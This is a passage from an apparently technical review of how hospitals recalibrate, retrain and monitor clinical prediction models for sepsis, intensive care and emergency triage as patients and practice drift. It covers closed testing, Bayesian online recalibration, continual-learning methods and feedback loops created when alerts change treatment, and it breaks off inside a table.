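The log-likelihood measures how well the predicted probabilities match the outcomes. The analyst compares the statistic with a chi-square distribution, which gives the improvement to expect by chance from the extra coefficients. For a model with k coefficients besides the intercept, the steps are:

1. Compare the revised model with the original (k + 1 degrees of freedom). If revision is not significantly better, keep the original and stop.
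2. Compare it with the model whose intercept alone has changed (k degrees of freedom). If revision is not significantly better, change only the intercept and stop.
3. Compare it with the model whose intercept and slope have changed (k − 1 degrees of freedom). If revision is not significantly better, change the intercept and slope. Otherwise, adopt the revised model.

In the prostate example, the test statistic in step 1 was 326, above the significance cut-off of about 15.5, so the model needed an update. In step 2 it was 7.3, below the cut-off of about 14.1, so the procedure chose the intercept change. In simulations where the original model was already right, the procedure recommended an update 5% to 8% of the time, most often in the smallest samples.

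The procedure can choose full revision even when it barely improves the predictions. Researchers in Rotterdam had developed a model to predict serious bacterial infection from data on 1,750 children who came to an emergency department with fever. Vergouwe and colleagues tested it on 2,019 later children at the same hospital, 223 of whom had such an infection. All three tests were significant, with p-values of 0.001, so the procedure chose full revision. The weight of a fast heart rate rose from −0.05 to 0.48, and the weight of looking ill fell from 0.32 to 0.07. But the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.94 after revision, compared with 0.96 before. The original model's intercept of −0.18 meant that a prediction of 20% corresponded to a true risk of about 17%. The tests detected a real change in the children, but they did not measure whether the update would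 alter any child's care, and a hospital might reasonably have changed only the intercept, or nothing.

The procedure also depends on re-estimating a regression's coefficients, so it does not suit a random forest. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test that works for any model of a yes-or-no outcome. The test compares the accuracy of each candidate update with that of the most extensive one and selects the simplest that is not significantly worse. In an illustration from Feng's lecture, the p-values for comparison with a completely new model are 0.001 for changing the intercept, 0.06 for changing the intercept and slope, and 0.1 for partial revision, so at the 5% level the test selects changing the intercept and slope.

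In simulations, the recommendations of the test by Davis and colleagues matched the kind of shift:

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Different mix of patients | No update or modest recalibration |
| Different event rate | Intercept correction |
| Different links between inputs and outcome | Refitting the model |

The updates the test recommended gave calibration as good as or better than more complex ones. On real admissions to US veterans' hospitals, when there were few new patients, the test sometimes recommended simpler updates than later performance suggested were best. This follows from its design, because a small sample rarely shows that a simpler update is significantly worse.

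### What happens when a hospital updates again and again?

Davis's group compared three long-term policies for updating models that predict death within 30 days in the veterans' hospitals: never updating, refitting the whole model every year, and applying whatever update the test recommended. The test mostly recommended recalibration, and not every year. Following it produced better calibrated predictions than either of the other policies. The amount and timing of updating also differed between types of model, so a hospital that puts all its models on one schedule will update some too often and others too rarely.

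The group later combined the test with continuous monitoring of a model that predicts acute kidney injury after cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which doctors thread a tube into the heart. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, this approach led to one retraining and two recalibrations in six years, and the updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk.

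Refitting does worst when each update has few events. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, show this clearly with US lung transplants, though these are outside acute care. Using 2,853 patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, they built a logistic regression to predict death within a year, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. A typical quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, so refitting had only about four deaths for each of the 15 parameters it estimated.

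| Policy, with quarterly updates on the latest quarter | AUROC | Calibration slope | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Change the intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 24 |
| Change the intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 24 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.575 | 0.12 | 12 |
| Refit everything | 0.570 | 0.02 | 24 |

A slope of 0.02 means that differences in predicted risk barely reflected differences in true risk. The closed testing procedure gave little protection, because it chose a full refit in five of the 24 quarters, and each refit replaced what the model had learned from thousands of earlier patients. Using two quarters of data for each update instead of one raised the procedure's slope to 0.77. Refitting also improved with more data, but even with eight quarters its slope was 0.76 and its AUROC 0.602, no better than changing the intercept alone. Death rates had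 fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, and an intercept correction handles that kind of change well.

The study updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a hospital could not update that quickly because it would not know who had survived for a year until a year had passed. In sepsis prediction, outcomes are known within days, so quarterly or even monthly recalibration is realistic if there are enough cases.

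For conditions in which survival is improving, Jenkins and colleagues describe a compromise called temporal recalibration. The analyst estimates the effects of the inputs from all available years, then sets the baseline risk from a recent period only. Without the recent baseline, a model built on five years of steadily changing outcomes would fit the middle of that period rather than the end, so it could already be out of date on the day it goes live.

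### Recalibrating after every patient

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to update the correction after every patient, the shortest possible delay. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution for α and β centred on the current correction. When a patient's outcome arrives, Bayes' rule updates the distribution, and the next patient's risk is an average over the corrections that remain plausible.

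The width of the prior controls how quickly the correction changes. A prior on α with a standard deviation of 0.3 carries about as much weight as 120 patients with a 10% risk, so a single unusual night in the emergency department barely affects the estimate. After 120 new patients, the estimate has moved about halfway to the value estimated from their data alone, and after 1,000 it has moved about nine-tenths of the way.

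This basic version, called BLR, assumes that one correction is right for the whole period, so patients from five years ago count as much as last week's. A variant called MarBLR lets the correction θ, which contains α and β, change from one patient to the next:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + Wₜ × Vₜ

Wₜ is 1 with a small probability q and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is a random step. Allowing for possible steps gives earlier patients less weight, so MarBLR adapts faster to a shift but also reacts more to random variation in the data.

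The guarantee concerns average loss. For each patient, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. At a predicted risk of 10%, it is 0.11 if the event does not happen and 2.3 if it does. Feng and colleagues define two kinds of regret:

Type I regret = average loss with updating − average loss of the locked model

Type II regret = average loss with updating − average loss of the best corrections chosen in hindsight

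Each counts as zero if the difference is negative. Type I regret measures the harm from updating, and type II regret the harm from updating too slowly. For BLR, with d numbers to estimate and T patients, the limit on type I regret is proportional to

(d / T) × ln(1 + T/d)

When the correction estimates two numbers, the limit falls more than 50-fold between 1,000 and 100,000 patients. With 1,000 patients, estimating 12 numbers instead of two makes the limit about four times as high, so the guarantee is weak for corrections with many inputs. MarBLR's limit has an additional term that does not shrink as patients accumulate, because MarBLR allows the correction to change over time. The analyst chooses the prior so that the limit stays within a tolerance, such as 5% of the original model's loss.

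The proof makes no assumption about how patients change over time or how good the original model is. It holds even if an opponent picks patients to make the method fail. It requires that the correction can return to the original model, so the original score must stay one of its inputs. It also requires correct outcomes for every patient, which are hard to obtain once alerts influence treatment.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a time. In simulations with 500 patients, calibration was poor at the start, when there was little data. The guarantee does not cover subgroups unless each has its own correction. In one simulation, a fifth of the patients belonged to a minority group, and the locked model's calibration error for them was 1.37 on an index where 0 is perfect. A single MarBLR correction for all patients reduced this to 0.59, compared with 0.18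 for the majority. When the correction took group membership into account, the error fell to 0.50 for the minority but rose to 0.23 for the majority.

Feng and colleagues also tested the method on records from 108,002 admissions to the university's hospitals in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung condition, partly from medicines given in the emergency department. The researchers trained it on the first 2,500 admissions.

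| Method | Average AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 0.904 | 1.53 |
| BLR, intercept and slope | 0.906 | 0.69 |
| MarBLR, intercept and slope | 0.907 | 0.45 |
| Repeated refitting alone | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| BLR, combining the original and refitted models | 0.924 | 0.43 |

Recalibration more than halved the calibration error and, as expected, hardly changed the ranking. Refitting improved the ranking, which is unsurprising since the original model was trained on only 92 cases of COPD. Combining the refitted model with the original kept that gain and also improved calibration. The researchers consider BLR sufficient in most settings because MarBLR was seldom much better. In the COPD data, though, MarBLR's recalibration was clearly more accurate, probably because the diagnosis rate kept falling.

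### Should the cause decide the remedy?

The COPD correction lowered patients' scores because hospital staff recorded the diagnosis less often. The method cannot show whether COPD became rarer or only its recording changed, as the recording of sepsis did under the new payment rules.

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to correcting a model without asking why it is wrong. Their main example is a model from Hospital A that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B recalibrates the model after finding it miscalibrated there, which turns out to be because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Which version is better depends on facts the calibration plot does not show. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, most other hospitals should use the original. If both grading styles are common, each hospital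 should use the version that matches its own. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong even at Hospital B.

Much of this argument concerns hospitals that borrow a model recalibrated elsewhere. A hospital with unusual grading harms no one by recalibrating only for its own patients. An imminent change in practice is a more serious problem for local updating, because the correction is outdated almost as soon as it is made. A hospital that recalibrated its sepsis model on patients from April 2020 would have had this problem when treatments and the mix of patients changed again.

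Swaminathan and colleagues' intensive-care example is PRE-DELIRIC, a Dutch model that predicts delirium, a state of acute confusion, from ten measurements taken within 24 hours of admission, including sedative and morphine use. In *Recalibration of the delirium prediction model for ICU patients (PRE-DELIRIC)*, van den Boogaard, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2014) tested the model on 1,824 patients in eight intensive care units in six countries. The AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 in the original Dutch data, and the model overestimated the risk. Adjusting the intercept and slope improved calibration.

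Swaminathan and colleagues trace the overestimate to differences in admission policy and sedation between units. If sedation is the cause, correcting the overall score also changes predictions for patients who are not sedated. Suppose two patients both have a predicted risk of 30%. One is sedated, and because her unit uses lighter sedation than the Dutch units did, her true risk is 20%. The other is not sedated, and his true risk is 30%. If such patients are equally common, recalibration gives both of them 25%. The average is now right, but her predicted risk is still too high and his, which was correct, is now too low. Changing the weight the model gives to sedation would correct her prediction and leave his unchanged.

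The simple correction may still have been good enough. In *Delirium prediction in the intensive care unit*, a later study of 2,178 patients at 11 hospitals in seven countries, PRE-DELIRIC was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.74. One formula can evidently give usable probabilities across units with different practices, although overall calibration would not reveal errors that cancel out between sedated and unsedated patients.

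Finding the cause usually points to a remedy, and sometimes the remedy is not recalibration:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A laboratory feed is late or sends a new code | Repair the feed and leave the model alone |
| Billing rules changed who receives the diagnosis | Redefine the outcome, then check calibration again |
| The event became rarer, but patients with it look the same | Change the intercept |
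| One treatment or test now means something different | Change the weight of that input |
| A short disruption, such as an influenza peak | Wait, or make a temporary correction with an end date |

Looking for the cause before recalibrating takes expertise and time, and patients receive wrong probabilities in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a partial explanation is often the best available, and they do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked for the cause. For a sepsis model whose predictions are twice the true risk, a sensible order is to check the data feeds and outcome definitions first, which may take a day, and then change the intercept, which is easy to reverse, before the slower questions are answered. Continuous methods such as BLR are designed to recalibrate without a search for the cause, so a hospital that uses one should monitor α and β and investigate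 when either changes quickly.

Knowing the cause of miscalibration also helps units that are too small to recalibrate. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and Swaminathan and colleagues consider a separate validation study in each one impractical. A five-bed unit would need a long time to collect 100 cases of delirium, but its staff can check in an afternoon whether they sedate patients the same way as the units whose data were used to build the model.

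## How is a model retrained, on which patients and how often?

Recalibration cannot repair a model that has become worse at ranking patients, for example because a new disease has arrived or a laboratory test now means something different. The hospital has to retrain such a model, and must decide which patients to train on and how often. These decisions can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the lung-transplant study, refitting on one quarter's patients at a time produced a much worse model than never updating.

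### Old patients or too few patients

| Training data | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All patients so far | The most events, including rare conditions | Recent changes have little influence |
| A sliding window, such as the latest two years | Outdated patients drop out | Fewer events |
| All patients, with more weight on recent ones | Old patients fade gradually | Someone has to choose how fast |
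| Only the newest batch, starting from the current weights (fine-tuning) | Fast, and needs no old records | The model can lose what it learned earlier |

Weighting multiplies each patient's contribution to the training error by a factor such as 0.5^(age of the record / h), where h is the half-life. With a half-life of one year, a patient from three years ago counts an eighth as much as one from today. If admissions are steady, all past patients together count as much as about 17 months of new ones.

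A simple case shows how the best window depends on the hospital. Suppose a hospital only wants to know its current event rate p, which changes steadily by d with each patient. An average over the latest n patients lags by half the window, so it is wrong by d × n/2. Chance adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The expected squared error is therefore

p(1 − p)/n + (d × n/2)²

and it is smallest at

n = (2p(1 − p)/d²)^(1/3)

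For an emergency department with 200 patients a day, 7% of them with sepsis, the best window for estimating the sepsis rate is about 19,000 patients, or three months, if the rate moves by one percentage point a year. For an intensive care unit with 600 admissions a year, a death rate of 10% and the same yearly drift, it is about 860 patients, or 17 months. The smaller unit needs older data because it has so few recent patients. Retraining a full model needs a longer window than this because estimating its many weights is noisier than estimating one rate. The formula does not apply to sudden changes, such as a new record system, after which data from earlier patients may be misleading however many there are.

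The COVID-19 survival models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* show what happens when a window is large enough for recalibration but too small for retraining. The researchers updated each model on its latest 2,000 patients, of whom about 220 had died. For a model built from boosted decision trees, the results over 25,677 later patients were:

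| Update | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 10.9 points |
| Intercept only | 0.759 | 1.5 points |
| Intercept and slope | 0.759 | 1.6 points |
| Retrain with the same inputs | 0.749 | 1.5 points |
| Choose the inputs again and retrain | 0.736 | 1.7 points |

Retraining the model corrected its probabilities no better than changing the intercept did, and it made the model worse at ranking patients. The researchers therefore chose to change the intercept.

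Retraining can do better with far more data. The largest comparison of training data in emergency care used 1,414,575 emergency calls from the Valencian region of Spain, from 2009 to 2019. A neural network used the answers recorded during each call to predict whether it was life-threatening, how long the response could wait, and whether the case belonged to the emergency service or to primary care. The researchers first trained the network on calls from 2009 to 2012, then updated it annually and tested each version on the following year's calls. They left out 2013 because the dispatch system changed that year. They compared training a new network on the latest year alone, fine-tuning the existing one on the latest year, and training on all years so far. Training a new network on the latest year alone did worst. The other two methods were nearly tied, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning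 because it needs less computing.

The questions that call-takers asked also changed over the decade. The network learns a list of numbers to represent each possible answer, and the researchers reserved spare lists for future answers. A new answer received its own list once it became common enough. This worked better than keeping the 2012 set of answers and treating every unfamiliar answer as "unknown".

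The gains reported in this experiment are differences in F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The best versions scored up to 4.9 percentage points higher than the region's triage protocol for life-threatening situations, 18.5 for response delay and 1.7 for the choice of service. The protocol is a decision tree written by experts. Much of that gain therefore comes from using a neural network at all, rather than from updating it. Compared with an earlier network not updated since 2012, the gains were up to 4.4 points for life-threatening situations and 11 for response delay. Even these may overstate the benefit of updating, because the new network also had a different design.

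### How often should retraining happen?

In a simulation of sepsis prediction, researchers used 112,972 stays at four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022. They trained models to predict sepsis 24 hours ahead, kept one copy locked, and retrained the other on each new batch of patients. They then tested both copies on the next batch. The boosted-tree models, which the researchers rebuilt each time on all old and new patients, gave these results at the end:

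| Simulation starts | New patients per retraining | AUROC, locked | AUROC, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6,000 (about two months) | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| January 2021 | 4,000 | 0.853 | 0.874 |

Dropping the oldest patients as new ones arrived made no notable difference. The researchers concluded that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, is probably adequate for sepsis. Their conclusion is reasonable, and retraining every two months did help. But they tried only one batch size for each starting date, so retraining twice a year might help just as much.

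A comparison in emergency triage suggests it might. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* retrained one Australian hospital's admission model on all past patients, either quarterly or every six months, and ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

| Schedule | AUROC | Average daily error in beds | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
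| Never | 0.875 | 7.4 | 0.047 |
| Every six months | 0.893 | 4.0 | 0.026 |
| Every quarter | 0.892 | 4.5 | 0.028 |

The small differences between the two schedules are within the margin of error. On both schedules, the bed forecasts became worse over the six years even though the AUROC rose. The researchers suspect that the old patients outweighed the new ones, and the visit counts support this. The model's worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave. By then the hospital had more than 436,000 earlier visits on file, so that quarter made up only about 4% of the data in the next retraining. Retraining on everything and then recalibrating on the last few months would keep the better ranking without calibrating the probabilities to patients from as far back as 2016, but the study did not test this combination.

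A hospital can also retrain a model only when an alarm goes off. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues got better results this way than by retraining at fixed intervals. However, the fixed intervals ranged from 7 to 60 days, while the best alarm-based setting allowed 120 days between updates, so some of the advantage may have come from updating less often. In the same study, retraining only on patients whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had flagged, did worse than retraining on all patients.

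Retraining without waiting for an alarm can improve a model that has not failed, and it does not depend on a detector that may miss the problem. In their review of clinical AI monitoring, Feng and colleagues note that hospitals rarely retrain this way. They suggest choosing a policy by testing the options on the hospital's own past records. For each candidate training window and schedule, the analyst steps through the years, trains only on patients whose outcomes the hospital would have known by that date, and scores the model on the patients who came next. The best policy will differ between hospitals, and testing on past records avoids having to find the right window by trial and error on live patients.

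### When the definition of the outcome changes

Retraining on a mixture of labels from an old and a new disease definition can make a model worse. The sepsis simulation imitated a change of definition by training the model on Sepsis-1, an older definition based on general signs of inflammation, and then switching to Sepsis-3, which requires organ failure. A model retrained on old patients with old labels and new patients with new ones ranked patients less accurately than the locked model for most of the simulation. Relabelling every past patient under Sepsis-3 and rebuilding the model raised its AUROC to 0.877, against 0.852 for the locked model.

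Most of that gain had little to do with the definition. A locked model trained on Sepsis-3 from the start had an AUROC of 0.853 on the same later patients, almost the same as the model trained on Sepsis-1. The two definitions overlap enough that the old model still ranked patients reasonably well, so a hospital in this position has time to relabel its records properly. For sepsis, software can apply the new definition to stored measurements, but relabelling takes far more work where specialists have to review every case again, as with heart scans.

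### Why training on new patients can erase old knowledge

Neural networks learn by small steps. In each step, every weight θ moves in the direction that reduces the error L on the current patients, by an amount that depends on a step size η:

θ ← θ − η × (gradient of L on the new patients)

This rule does not protect accuracy on earlier patients. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes its sepsis model every August on patients from June and July. Hardly any of them have influenza, so the weights that separated influenza from bacterial sepsis can drift without raising the training error, and the drop in accuracy appears only in December. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Subasri and colleagues saw it between hospitals in Toronto, where the model became worse at academic hospitals the more data from community hospitals they used for fine-tuning.

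Some forgetting is desirable. For example, a model no longer needs what it learned about a troponin test that the laboratory has stopped running. Experiments on forgetting usually score a model on every earlier batch of data, so a method can do well by retaining knowledge that has become useless. A hospital needs accuracy on the patients it will see next, so it should check mainly whether the model has become less accurate for types of patients who will return, such as those with winter infections.

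Rebuilding a model on all past records keeps it from forgetting what it learned from earlier patients, and boosted-tree models are usually updated this way anyway. Continual learning methods train on successive batches of data while trying to preserve earlier knowledge. They are meant for cases where the old records are unavailable, for example because a hospital has to delete them or a vendor moves a model between hospitals that cannot share patient data.

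### Replaying old patients and protecting old weights

Replay keeps a small sample of earlier patients and mixes them into each new round of training. If s is the number of batches so far, including the new one, the usual rule is

θ ← θ − η × [ (1/s) × (gradient on new patients) + (1 − 1/s) × (gradient on stored patients) ]

By the fourth batch, the new patients have a quarter of the influence and the stored patients have three quarters. If the store is small, the network trains on the same few patients repeatedly and starts to fit their peculiarities.

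Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead makes it costly to change the weights that mattered for earlier patients. It adds a penalty to the training error:

L = L(new patients) + (λ/2) × sum over i of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance as the average squared gradient of the error on earlier patients, which is large if a small change in the weight would disturb their predictions. Each step then becomes

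θᵢ ← θᵢ − η × [ (gradient on new patients) + λ × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*) ]

Suppose two weights both equal 2, and the error on the new patients is θ²/2 for each weight, so training on those patients alone would move both to 0. With λ = 1, a weight with importance 4 ends at 1.6, while one with importance 0.1 ends at 0.18. The hospital can calculate the importances before it deletes the old records, so the method does not require storing any patient records.

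In *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in intensive care. They trained networks on the Boston hospital's records and then on patients from one of four US regions, to predict death, deterioration, length of stay and 25 acute conditions. Combining EWC with a modified form of replay worked better than either method alone. The modified replay gives stored patients less weight in later rounds and uses each of them at most once. With 10,000 new patients and 500 stored ones, for example, one stored patient joins the training after every 20 new ones. Each test involved only two data sources, which had equal weight under both the original and the modified rule, so any gain from the modification must have come from replaying less often. The study also tested a shift between hospitals,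 so it gives little evidence about a single hospital whose patients change over the years.

*Continual learning of longitudinal health records* (Armstrong and Clifton, 2021) compared eight methods on a longer sequence of hospitals. The networks predicted death from 48 hours of intensive-care data and were trained on one hospital after another. The replay methods stored data from 256 patients per hospital. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, after 35 hospitals. Guessing scores 50%.

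| Training method | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Simple feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals' data so far | 56.0% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| Newest hospital only | 52.2% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| EWC | 51.9% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Plain replay | 52.8% | 52.9% | 52.7% |
| Gradient episodic memory | 54.0% | 55.5% | 58.1% |

After so many hospitals, elastic weight consolidation did no better than no protection against forgetting. Armstrong and Clifton think that each round of penalties leaves the weights less room to move, until no set of weights suits all the hospitals. Gradient episodic memory, which stores patient records and adjusts any training step that would increase the error on them, performed best. Penalty methods did well when there were only a few changes. When the data moved between types of intensive care unit, a method that keeps the new network's outputs close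 to the old one's scored 61.8% with the recurrent network, compared with 56.6% without protection.

None of these networks would be much use at a bedside, since after 35 hospitals they all score within about eight points of guessing. Armstrong and Clifton also labelled the work as in progress, with several experiments unfinished. Their only test involving time moved through the four seasons. In three of the four designs, networks without protection against forgetting scored 67% to 68%, against 64% to 66% for training on all the data. They suspect that the hidden dates in the Boston database blurred the real seasonal changes. Feng and colleagues note that random date shifts have this effect in public hospital records generally, which helps explain why so many experiments on forgetting move between hospitals instead of years. The Valencian calls kept their years, and fine-tuning on them without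 protection against forgetting matched training on all the data.

### Can a hospital avoid retraining?

One alternative is to prepare a model for change in advance. Ordinary training minimises the average error on past patients. Distributionally robust training minimises the error under the worst of a set of plausible future populations:

choose θ to minimise the maximum, over populations Q in the set, of the average error under Q

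The model gives up some accuracy on patients like those of the past so that it loses less if patients change. This protects only against changes included in the set, so an unforeseen disease can still make the model unreliable. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, applied this idea to predicting suicide risk outside emergency and intensive care, using records from Mass General Brigham from 2005 to 2021 and from Duke University's health system. They report that their method limited the yearly loss of performance during the change of diagnostic codes and the pandemic, without retraining on later patients or needing their outcomes. The evidence for related methods is less encouraging. Subasri and colleagues cite studies in which techniques meant to make models robust to unseen populations had little effect on hospital records and did worse than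 ordinary training in other fields.

Another approach starts with a model already trained on a very large collection of other data. The Valencian researchers wrote each recorded answer as text and represented its words with ALBERT, a language model trained on general Spanish text, so that their model could interpret a new answer from the first day. Over the years to 2019, this predicted life-threatening situations and response delay less well than learning new representations from the region's own recent data as the answers appeared. The two methods were about equally good for the choice of service. A model pretrained on millions of patient records might do better than one trained on general text.

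*Continual Learning without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) describes a network whose weights never change after the initial training. The network receives a set of labelled examples along with each new case and predicts by comparing the case with the examples. The user adapts the network by adding examples to the set. On images of handwritten characters and on chest X-rays, it was competitive with other continual-learning methods and lost little performance on earlier data. The paper does not test it on hospital records of vital signs and laboratory results.

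With this design, the hospital must keep real patients' data available whenever the model runs, which raises the same privacy problem as replay. It still has to either include old examples or use only a few. The network gives zero probability to any diagnosis that has no stored example. Although the weights stay fixed, every addition to the stored set can change patients' predictions, so a hospital would have to test additions much as it tests a retrained model.

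### Has any model updated itself in live use?

Northwell Health, a group of hospitals in the New York area, widely used the original COVID-19 survival calculator to help decide on level of care and discharge and to plan staffing, but the self-updating version ran only on stored records. The researchers trained it on 7,346 patients from the first seven weeks of the pandemic, then ran it through the next two years of records in order. The program updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and actual survival in its window of patients exceeded 3 percentage points. Survival rose from 77% in the early patients to 89% in the later ones, so the gap grew to 11.9 points for the locked calculator, which was never updated. Over a wide range of thresholds, using it would have been worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. Recalibration brought the gap down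 to 1.6 points.

The replay was more realistic than most because a new version took effect only after the 28 days needed to learn who had survived. The researchers showed that ignoring this delay made the results look too good. But they chose the window of 2,000 patients and the 3-point limit by trying out options on data up to November 2021, which covers most of the period on which they then reported results. Only the last few months, when the omicron variant dominated, tested the method on patients whose data had not been used to make those choices.

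The other retraining results for acute care in this section also come from stored records. In practice, according to Feng and colleagues, most updates to clinical models have been single corrections made when someone saw the need, often with hand-checked data. COMPOSER was in live use but did not need its retraining plan during the study. The researchers who simulated sepsis drift planned a trial in the same four hospitals to compare retrained models with locked ones. Studies on stored records cannot replace such a trial, because a live system has to retrain on late and missing data, and on patients whose treatment its own alerts have changed.

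## What happens when doctors act on the predictions a model later learns from?

Hospitals use alerts to change treatment, and better treatment changes patient outcomes. If a hospital then uses those outcomes to evaluate or retrain the model, it creates a feedback loop. The model's own alerts distort the data, unlike ordinary drift, which comes from outside the model. The distortion grows as the alerts become more effective.

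### How retraining can remove a useful alert

In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients, 40 would deteriorate under ordinary care. The model predicts a 40% risk for each of them, which is above the alert threshold of 30%. Doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, so only 20 patients deteriorate. When the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version predicts a 20% risk for similar patients and no longer triggers an alert. Doctors go back to ordinary care, and the risk returns to 40%. If each retraining uses only patients seen since the previous one, the alert switches on and off with every update.

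This happens only if the alerts change what doctors do, the added treatment works, and doctors drop it when the alerts stop. The model must also have no input that shows who received the treatment, and the alert threshold must lie between the risk with treatment and the risk without it. At a threshold of 15%, the retrained model would still trigger alerts, though its scores would be half what they should be.

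Partial versions of these conditions produce partial distortion:

recorded risk = r × (1 − w × a × e)

Here r is the risk under ordinary care, w is the share of training patients who arrived after the launch, a is the share of alerts that doctors act on, and e is the fraction by which treatment cuts the risk. In the example, w and a are 1 and e is 0.5. If doctors acted on only 55% of the alerts, the share of COMPOSER alerts that nurses chose to notify a doctor about, the recorded risk would be 29%, and the retrained model would still drop the alert. If half the training patients had also arrived before the launch, the recorded risk would be about 35%, and the model would keep the alert.

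Recalibration has the same weakness. An intercept correction fitted to these records would lower predicted risk for every patient, including those whose treatment the alerts had not changed.

### Does repeated updating settle down?

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), by Liley and colleagues, treats the problem in general terms. A refitted score estimates a patient's risk given that staff are responding to the old score. Write h(ρ, x) for the true risk of a patient with data x when staff see the score ρ. Then

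new score(x) = h(old score(x), x)

When doctors act on a score, a new score trained on the resulting patient data is accurate only while the old one stays in use, but the hospital removes the old score when it installs the new one. Liley and colleagues call updating "naive" if it ignores this effect, and show that repeating it makes the scores either converge or oscillate.

The threshold example oscillates because a small change in the score, from just above 30% to just below, takes a patient from full treatment to none. If higher scores instead bring steadily more treatment, so that the risk at score ρ is 40% × (1 − ρ), successive versions of the model predict 40%, 24%, 30%, 28% and 29%, and settle at 28.6%. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) states more generally that retraining reaches a fixed point if the model's influence on the data is small.

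A stable score can still mislead doctors. The 28.6% score matches the records, so it would pass a calibration check, but the same patients have a 40% risk without the extra treatment. A doctor who takes the score as the risk without that treatment will treat too few of them.

### When a false alarm comes true

A prediction is self-negating when it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts this with self-fulfilling predictions, using an example from end-of-life care. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The records make the prediction look correct even if the patient would have survived with treatment. Nobody can observe afterwards whether that was the case.

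Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. They then updated the model on the altered records, chose a new threshold to keep the recorded false-positive rate at 20%, and repeated these steps.

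In the simulation, when doctors always trusted the model, its false-positive rate on unaltered records rose with each update as more survivors crossed the threshold. The AUROC of a logistic regression stayed stable because the ranking of patients hardly changed. Without the feedback loop, a random forest updated every year did much better than one that had not been updated since 1997, but with the loop it did worse. Refitting on the past year's patients was among the worst policies in this simulation, although Nestor and colleagues had found that it adapted fastest to Boston's change of record software. Doctors who overrode some of the predictions slowed the damage considerably.

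The simulation is a worst case. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with ordinary care, and the model, with a 20% false-positive rate, wrongly flags 180 of them. If doctors always followed the model and every wrongly flagged patient died, recorded deaths would rise from 100 to 280, and nearly two-thirds of them would result from the model's errors. Any intensive care unit would notice a change that large, but one that followed such predictions only occasionally could miss a smaller change.

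In a later study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined which design choices limit the damage. They use "error amplification" only for wrong predictions that corrupt later outcomes, and treat successful prevention as a separate problem. In the Boston data, a strict threshold with a false-positive rate of 9% kept the AUROC higher over the years than the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which had a rate of 19%. At a false-positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because it was flexible enough to fit the corrupted outcomes. Standard ways of restraining a network, such as penalising large weights, reduced the damage substantially. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* similarly finds, from theory, that such penalties limit a model's influence on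 its own future data.

Updating more often did little harm when each version trained on all the data so far, but much more with a sliding window. Once the original patients had dropped out of the window, outcomes altered by doctors' responses to alerts made up a larger share of the training data. The previous section's reasons for favouring recent patients are therefore weaker once alerts are live.

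### How large is the effect in intensive care?

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest simulation of the problem, which used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The study covers three scenarios. In the first two, the researchers set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured the loss of specificity.

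| Scenario | Loss compared with no influence on care |
|---|---|
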